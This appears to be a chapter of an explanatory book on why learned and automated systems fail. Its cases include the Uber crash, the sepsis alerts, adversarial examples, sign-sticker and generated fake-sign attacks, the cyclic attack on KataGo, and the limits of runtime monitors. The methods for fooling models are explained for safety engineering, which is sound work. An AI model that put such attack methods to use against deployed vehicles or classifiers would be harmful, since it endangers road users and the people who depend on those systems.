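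Suppose each case has probability p of being of a certain kind. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in N cases is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance of not seeing it in N cases and then seeing it in the next is p(1 − p)ᴺ. For small p, the first is almost exactly N times the second. This holds for every rare kind, so the number of kinds seen once, divided by N, estimates the chance that the next case is of a new kind.

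Good and Turing's formula doesn't measure how dangerous the kinds of case missing from the data are, and it assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. A woman pushing a bicycle across a road could be classed as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a separate kind.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 110 metres away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software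 made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the last two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
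| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it assumed that she would travel along the lane she was in.

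The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the person's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it travelled in 2.1 seconds at its current speed. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop in time. By design, the system then delayed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over, but it didn't alert her. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed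 the system to brake hard just to make one less severe. The system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

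The operator, who was the last safeguard, had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video and that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. This operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes, on a route she had completed 73 times and Uber's fleet had completed about 50,000 times.

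Herzberg's death was only partly the result of an unforeseeable situation, because people cross roads between junctions every day and the designers had left this out. Their written rules made things worse. When the software was uncertain what she was, it discarded its information about where she was going. A Victorian signalman kept his signal at danger whatever was in the block, and Uber's car likewise didn't need to identify the object, only to detect that something was moving into its lane.

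Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but it is little help in judging how the software would handle hazards still missing from its list.

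### A hospital alarm and a house buyer

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, supplied a learned model that calculated each patient's risk and alerted staff when it was high. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

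Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan, the model scored 0.63. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold changes how many alerts staff receive but can't improve this score, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

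A different mix of patients probably explains only part of the gap. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the same patient could count as having sepsis in one test but not in the other. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it sometimes detected that a doctor already suspected an infection.

The pandemic caused a clearer case of distribution shift. In the spring of 2020, many patients had a fever and fast breathing because of Covid-19. Alerts across 24 hospitals rose by more than 40%, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

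Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell within a few months. Software helped set its offers, which depended on a forecast of each home's resale price, and Zillow bore the loss if the forecast was too high. House prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021 and then slowed. Between July and September, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the programme and lay off about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

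Mistakes about individual homes mattered less than mistakes about the market. If each valuation is wrong by about 5%, independently of the others, the errors over 9,680 homes average out to about 0.05%. But if the forecast for the whole market is 3% too high, Zillow overpays for every home, by about $100 million in total at $350,000 each. This is a common-cause failure, like the snow at Abbots Ripton, and buying more homes doesn't average it out. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the homes Zillow bought weren't a representative sample of the homes it had valued.

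The software wasn't solely to blame. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had raised offers above the software's figures to buy more homes. Zillow sold its remaining homes and in 2022 agreed to show its customers offers from a rival, Opendoor, instead. It kept publishing its own price estimates, whose errors cost it much less.

### General-purpose models in 2026

All these systems learned from narrow sets of examples. The general-purpose models of 2026 have trained on a large share of what people have written and photographed, which probably includes many examples of snow, sepsis and women pushing bicycles. Such broad training may largely remove the problem of unfamiliar cases.

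Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for and against this in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with the same task but different names, layout or details.

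The five best of 18 newer and older models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People working alone correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one per family, even though the researchers had dropped questions that too many people failed. The models did about as well on the variations as on the originals, so they hadn't just memorised one wording. Each of the top five could solve at least one version in every family.

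But when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions produced few failures. A designer who uses one company's model to check another's therefore can't assume they will fail independently.

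The study didn't ask people to answer each question 16 times, so it doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models. If people's mistakes were random, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. The questions also came from a search for the models' weaknesses, so the models may fail much less often in everyday use.

Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst, and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or mistaking a direction. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A tester who relies on what people find difficult will therefore test the wrong things.

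Broad training can even cause errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition. This error may be more likely the more often a model has seen the original riddle.

The optimists are partly right about covariate shift. If broad training raises accuracy on rare cases from 60% to 95%, the storm in the earlier example lowers the score by less than one point instead of nearly eight. But no archive contains next spring's house prices, and a model can't learn from old examples that a hospital has changed its definition of a disease. An accuracy of 98% is also far from one failure in 100 million hours. A 2026 study by Rabanser and others, cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than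 their accuracy. Someone who finds a version of a question that a model always gets wrong can ask it every time, even if ordinary users will seldom come across it.

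## Opponents since 2004: people who exploit or adapt to the system

Engineers usually judge a system by its average loss, in which each failure counts according to how often it occurs in ordinary use. If the system has an opponent, they also need to know its worst-case loss, the loss on the most damaging input that the opponent can produce. With P(x) for the probability of input x and L(x) for the loss it causes:

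average loss = Σ P(x) L(x)

worst-case loss = max L(x), over every x that an opponent can produce

Suppose one input in a million wrongly opens a gate, at a cost of $1 million each time. The average loss is $1 per use, but anyone who knows the input can cause the $1 million loss on every use, so its rarity offers no protection once someone has found it. With a copy of the software that handles 1,000 inputs a second, an opponent would find it by blind guessing in about 17 minutes on average, and most opponents have better methods.

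The third of the five classical assumptions, that nobody tries to cause failure, matters most because the other four depend on it. An opponent can create a situation that isn't on the designers' list, disable two independent controllers on the same day, or act when the operator is looking elsewhere. Even a safe stop may be what the opponent wants, as it is for pranksters who halt driverless taxis. But many machines never face an opponent, because an opponent needs a motive, access to the system, and some time or money.

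### Spam filters and secrecy

Spam filters were among the first widely used learned systems with determined opponents. An early filter learned a score for each word, based on how much more often it occurred in spam than in ordinary email, and added up the scores in each message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how this worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When programmers changed the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones.

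Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game. The spammer wants to get below the filter's threshold as cheaply as possible, since every change may cost him sales. Suppose a message scores 4 points too many, and he can choose from four changes:

| Change | Points removed | Cost in lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Break up "pills" with full stops | 3 | $20 |
| Add "invoice" | 2 | $10 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.5 | $5 |
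| Add "Tuesday" | 1 | $5 |

The cheapest solution is to add all three innocent words, which removes 4.5 points for $20. He does this if getting the message through is worth more than $20 to him.

The filter can also calculate how a spammer would alter a message. When a message looks innocent, an adapted filter checks which spam messages a spammer could easily have turned into it. In experiments, such a filter did much better than an ordinary one. But the spammer can then adapt to the new filter, and Dalvi and colleagues mainly analysed a single move by each side. They didn't expect anyone to automate the contest completely.

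They also explained why this differs from ordinary distribution shift. Spammers change their messages in whatever way the filter handles worst, whereas snow doesn't fall mainly on the roads that a car handles badly. Methods for tracking gradual change don't account for changes that target a system's weaknesses.

The game assumes that each side knows everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic, but they also gave efficient methods for learning enough about a hidden filter of this kind to get past it. Keeping a filter secret may therefore not protect it. A spammer with his own account can send himself messages and see which ones arrive, though email providers can slow him down by limiting such tests. Secrecy also prevents honest outsiders from examining the filter and reporting its flaws.

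### Adversarial examples

*PHANTOM* (2025), a paper on attacks against connected vehicles, dates the discovery of a similar weakness in neural networks to 2013. That year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network mislabel a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues explained them with simple addition. Take a model that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign". The weights are positive or negative, with an average size of 0.1. An opponent who knows them lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every other pixel by 0.01. All the changes push the total the same way, and it falls by

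10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.

No pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range, but the total has fallen from 5 to −5. Such a model might convert those totals to 99.3% and 0.7% confidence in a stop sign. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its effects on the total mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically moves the total by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, a hundredth as much. An engineer who tested the model with random noise would therefore conclude that it was very stable.

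Many neural networks behave almost like simple sums when the changes to their input are small. Not everyone thinks this is the whole explanation. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on real patterns in photographs that people don't notice, and that opponents alter those patterns. This would help explain why a picture made to fool one network often fools another.

One defence is to train the network on attacks. The developer repeatedly searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to reduce its average error on the altered pictures. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues did this with small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their network correctly labelled 46% of the photographs under a strong attack that almost always fooled an ordinary network. But it correctly labelled only 87% of unaltered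 photographs, against 95% with ordinary training, and the searches made training several times slower.

Training on attacks doesn't guarantee protection against an attack that the developer's search missed, but a mathematical bound can. In the simple sum, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel can't move the total by more than 10, so a picture with a total above 10 is certain to keep its label. The picture with a total of 5 is safe only against changes smaller than 0.005 per pixel.

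Such bounds are much harder to calculate for large networks. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues obtained them by adding random noise to many copies of a photograph, having the network label each copy, and taking the most common label. If a large enough majority of the copies get that label, no small change to the original photograph can alter the result. They could guarantee the correct label for 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested, against changes up to a chosen size, but they used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph.

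Such a guarantee does not cover larger changes. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, and an opponent can also tilt a sign or put up a new one. The mathematician has to list the permitted changes in advance, so the guarantee again depends on the first classical assumption.

### Road signs in the laboratory and on the road

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, designed to work from many distances and angles. A neural network they had trained classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 85% of the video frames from a moving car.

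Cars on sale were much harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on four car models. Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original experiments.

One likely reason is that commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach. If the approach lasts 30 video frames and a sticker has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one, the chance of hiding it in all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Storing detections should help an attack that uses a fake sign. If the software mistakes a pattern for a sign in only 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once during the same approach is 96%.

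About a year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tested fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that the software recognizes as traffic signs. The patterns fooled the commercial systems of two leading car brands 97% of the time. In simulations of a complete driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

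A misread sign doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites experiments in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans ahead. Laboratory results can therefore greatly overstate the danger to cars on sale. But the 28 failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because most were designed for other systems and a persistent opponent needs only one success.

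Researchers also keep finding new kinds of attack. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A machine with two cameras estimates distance by finding the same point in both images, but a repeating pattern contains many points that look alike, so the machine can match the wrong ones.

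In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) misled 12 image-recognition models with an infrared display that people can't see. The attack works only at dawn or at night, and only on cameras without an infrared filter. Fitting a filter is a simple defence, but some driver-assistance cameras need infrared to work in the dark.

A training method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) raised correct readings of one altered speed limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16. The test was very small, using four photographs and four networks. The researchers left for later work how well the method resists attacks designed specifically against it.

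Cars that can read text may also follow a command written on a sign. The Drive doesn't yet consider this a danger to existing vehicles, but people already plant instructions in text that software agents read.

Railways rely heavily on the law for protection against sabotage, because a fence won't stop a determined intruder. An English law of 1861 allows a life sentence for anyone who puts an object on the track, moves the points or shows a false signal in order to obstruct or wreck a train. Many places also punish people who damage road signs. But Ma and colleagues point out that their patterns break no traffic regulations, because they look like ordinary street art or advertising. A law against deliberately misleading a vehicle would cover the patterns, much as the railway law covers false signals, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. Police also have to find the offender, which is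 easier when someone tampers with a railway than when someone sends spam from another country.

### Go

A program that plays Go should be much easier to secure than one that drives on a road. Two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. The rules are short, and an opponent can only make legal moves. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. They learn by playing against themselves, so they have practised against an opponent from the start.

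In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The new program won more than 97% of their games, even though it plays poorly enough that amateurs can easily beat it.

An early version of the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had legal moves outside its own territory, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The rule blocked this attack, but training the adversary further produced the cyclic attack.

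In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts can copy the method without a computer's help, and it also works against other leading Go programs.

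*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the table, search means the number of positions the defender examines before each move. Examining 64 positions is enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

| Defence | Games lost to the original attacker | Games lost to a new attacker | Search against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add positions from known attacks to KataGo's training | None | 65% | 4,096 |
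| Train for nine rounds against an attacker that also keeps learning | A few per cent at most | 81% | 512 |
| Use a different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The attackers took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched more, examining 4,096 positions. But the attacker in the first row won 27% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added the latest attacks to the program's training in February 2024, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions.

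Resisting a known attack is fairly easy. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the defence failed against slightly different rings, which a person would find no harder to handle. KataGo's developer had suspected that the program's type of network was the cause, because it may judge a group of stones too locally, but the third defence, which used a different type, failed as well. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself always meets an opponent with the same blind spots.

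Fixed rules limit an opponent's moves, but they don't prevent a program that learned to play from making mistakes. A signal engineer could check lever positions one by one, but Go has far too many positions for that, and nobody wrote out how KataGo should judge them. The experiments favoured the attackers, who could practise against a copy of the program that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that adapts while someone is looking for its weaknesses might do better, but they didn't test one.

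In ordinary play, KataGo is still much stronger than people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it, receiving a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He won the third by eleven and a half (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

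A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing like an idiot. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the news site 凤凰网, the person makes messy moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favour. Ke gave no game records, and nobody can check his belief that he could have beaten AlphaGo this way in 2017, because its developer has retired it. But his description fits the published experiments. If he is right, someone who knows the weakness can give such a program a nine-stone head start and still win, while the best human player needs a two-stone head start to beat it by playing well.

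### Loan applicants and strategic classification

Most people who adapt to an automated system want a loan or a job rather than to make the system fail, so they change whatever they think affects its decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015, presented at a conference in 2016) models this as a game. A player called Jury chooses a rule, and a player called Contestant can then change his details, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to judge Contestant by his original details.

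Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can raise their scores for $10 a point by moving debts between cards, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay. Each is willing to spend up to $400 to get the loan. If the bank sets the threshold at 600, everyone who started with 560 or more can get a loan. If it sets the threshold at 640, people who started with 600 can still reach it, but someone who started with 599 would have to spend $410. The bank now lends to exactly the people it wanted. But if scores are evenly spread, those who started between 600 and 639 have to spend an average of $205 to get a loan they already deserved.

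The higher threshold also works only if everyone faces the same costs. Someone who pays $5 for each point added to their score can get from 560 to 640, while someone who pays $20 a point can't get there from 619. The bank then lends to the first person and rejects the second, who was the better risk.

Some applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, which also makes them more likely to repay. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that a designer who wants to encourage such improvements without rewarding tricks has to know what causes people to repay. A model that has only learned which details correlate with repayment doesn't provide that knowledge.

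Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal rule for simple kinds of cost, such as a fixed price per point. The general problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

The bank could also keep the threshold at 600 and check some applications. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that earlier theory had neglected this option. If the bank checks one in ten applications and fines people $5,000 for raising their scores artificially, the expected fine is $500, which is more than the loan is worth to them. Honest applicants no longer have to spend $205, but the bank has to pay for the checks and will sometimes fine the wrong person.

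### Predictions that change the data

A system's decisions can also change people's circumstances, even if nobody tries to influence the system. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it considers risky, which changes their finances. It also notes that Zillow's price estimates affect the sale prices they are meant to predict.

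Economists have long known about this problem. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued before the Second World War that a published economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Later economists showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift caused by using the model, and counts adversarial attacks as one form of it.

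Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining on new data, which creates the cycle described in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). The model's predictions change the world, the world produces new data, and developers train the next model on those data. Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest payments enough to add half a point to the default rate:

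actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Suppose each percentage point of default risk that a bank predicts adds 0.5 points to the actual default rate. The bank predicts 4%, and 6% of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 6%, but 7% default. Further retraining leads to default rates of 7.5% and then 7.75%, approaching 8%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if people's circumstances react weakly enough to the predictions. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the error would grow with every retraining.

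A prediction that has stopped changing can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match the outcomes they produce but explain none of the differences between people. In the bank example, half of the defaults at 8% happen only because the bank predicted them, but an auditor comparing the model with the latest data would find it perfectly accurate.

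## Design responses since 2001: stated limits, monitors and fallbacks

Training a learned system on more examples and on attacks makes it fail less often, but nobody can list the mistakes that remain. Engineers therefore restrict where the system may work, watch for unfamiliar inputs, keep a simpler system ready to take over, and sometimes rebuild the surroundings, as the railways did. Regulators increasingly want companies to argue that these measures are enough.

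### Stating the limits

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the conditions a system is designed to handle its operational design domain, or ODD. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a definition that includes weather, place, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. J3016 also uses the ODD to define levels of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself within its ODD, but a person has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over, and a Level 5 car, which nobody has built, would not be limited to an ODD.

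*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explains that engineers usually write an ODD as a tree, with general headings such as weather branching into specific ones such as rain. The international standard ISO 34503 supplies a common set of headings.

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle between its station and its hospital. The shuttle brakes at only 2 m/s², because passengers may be standing, and takes half a second to react. At a speed of v metres per second it needs 0.5v + v²/4 metres to stop, which is 20 metres at 8 m/s (29 km/h). Its ODD might look like this:

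| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One mapped 3 km route | Satellite positioning |
| Speed | Up to 8 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Visibility | Sensors can detect a person 20 m away | Laser echoes from walls at known distances |
| Time | Daylight | Clock |
| Road surface | No snow or ice | Thermometer, wheel slip |
| Traffic control | No roadworks, no police directing traffic | Cameras, notices from the town |

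The clock is reliable, but a thermometer can't detect a patch of ice in the shade. The shuttle needs learned software to recognise a police officer's gestures, which is the same kind of software the limits are meant to protect. Harel and colleagues listed police instructions and poorly marked diversions among the things that people handle routinely but automated vehicles still handled inadequately in 2020.

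A limit can also depend on another condition. If fog reduces the shuttle's sensor range to 12 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of 6 m/s, and at 6 metres it gives 4 m/s. The shuttle can then slow down instead of stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a move towards using the ODD this way, with a monitor that restricts the vehicle's behaviour as it approaches a limit.

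Strict limits reduce how often a system can operate. If each of six conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold only 74% of the time, and the hospital has no shuttle for the rest. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes the same trade-off across industries. Driverless metros and caged robots need no supervision because their surroundings are restricted, while a person usually watches automation in very open places, though driverless taxis have since become an exception.

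A written ODD also lets engineers check their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The software's ODD requires clear daylight, a marked and fully visible runway, and an approach within set distances and angles, such as a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met the limits on distance and angle, and the researchers discarded the rest.

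They couldn't check the weather because the data didn't include it. Their monitor compared only the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits, so it couldn't detect fog either, although the ODD excluded fog.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 26262, the older standard for road vehicles, deals with parts and programs that break. ISO 21448, which followed in 2022, deals with vehicles that hurt someone although nothing has broken, because the design couldn't handle the situation. It divides situations into four areas, shown here with examples for the shuttle:

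| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian waits at a crossing | Low sun hides a red light |
| **Unknown** | A marching band fills the road, and the shuttle waits behind it | The shiny side of a parked lorry reflects the lasers, and the shuttle misses a child |

The situations in the bottom row become known once someone writes them down, which is the purpose of the standard. Engineers look for unknown hazards through analysis and testing, then make each one harmless. They can improve the shuttle or narrow its ODD, for example by suspending the service while the sun is low.

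ISO 21448 asks developers to keep reducing risk until what remains is acceptable, but they can't measure the risk from hazardous situations they haven't identified. The Good-Turing formula only estimates the probability of encountering any unseen situation, including harmless ones. The standard leaves deliberate attacks to security standards.

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that society can responsibly use a black-box learned system without understanding how it works, by enclosing it in a physical or virtual space where it does its job without harming people. To build this enclosure, people need to know the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

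Robbins's requirements work well for a machine that sorts tomatoes. Its input is a picture taken under a fixed lamp, its only outputs are "keep" and "reject", and a mistake wastes one tomato at most. The requirements work less well for a car. A car also has few outputs, since it can only steer, brake and accelerate, but each of them can kill someone, and its inputs are not restricted the way the sorter's are. The requirements would still have helped the designers of Ariane 5, whose guidance unit came without a statement of its operating limits.

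Critics object that stating a limit shifts the difficulty to detecting when a vehicle has passed it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls it inevitable that vehicles in open surroundings will sometimes leave their operational design domain (ODD), and Koopman and Widen warned that detecting this is the harder part. A shuttle that may not drive in snow still has to recognise snow. That is easier than driving in it, but designers can't list conditions in the ODD that they didn't foresee.

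### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the system is in use. One monitor in the runway study measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and number of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were more extreme than those of nearly all the training images. Another recorded the range of the network's internal values when the network correctly found a runway, and rejected results when those values fell outside that range.

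Dario and colleagues point out that a model can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. A monitor that flags only unusual pictures may also miss adversarial examples, which can look ordinary.

Rare events create a further problem. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones, and one input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. Among a million inputs there are then

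- 100 unfamiliar ones, which set off 95 alarms, and
- 999,900 familiar ones, which set off 9,999 alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. The shuttle takes ten pictures a second, so it has a false alarm about every ten seconds and can't stop for each one. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The shuttle could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by mistake about once every 28 hours. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a puddle that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Waiting also delays the response to real problems. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) weighs the delay in noticing a real change against the average time between false alarms. Improving one usually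 worsens the other.

Monitors have performed poorly in recent tests on realistic data. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors on four programs that plan a car's path. With one false alarm every two minutes, the proposed monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which a program planned a collision. To catch 71% to 84%, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds. The programs planned paths for recorded drives and didn't control a car, and they planned collisions every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than a car in service could. The 50 minutes of recordings were too short to measure performance at one false alarm an hour, which would be closer to a useful rate.

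Such results can go unnoticed when tests report only a detection rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also reports the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of abnormal ones. That share is zero for a perfect detector and about 95% for a useless one. By a similar measure, the surveillance video detectors tested in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) were useless on footage from unfamiliar datasets. When set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, they typically raised 32,456 false alarms an hour, which is about 90% of all frames at ten frames a second. They still raised 26,406 an hour on footage like their training data.

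### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's predictions and guarantees how often the true value will fall within it. For example, if engineers want the shuttle's software to be wrong at most 10% of the time about where a pedestrian will be two seconds later, the method sets a margin around the predicted position that contains the pedestrian's actual position at least 90% of the time.

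1. They record 99 pedestrians who were not in the training data.
2. For each one they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This distance is the score.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
4. Around every new prediction, the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres.

If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the previous 99, they will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 90%. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, but a poor model gets a larger circle.

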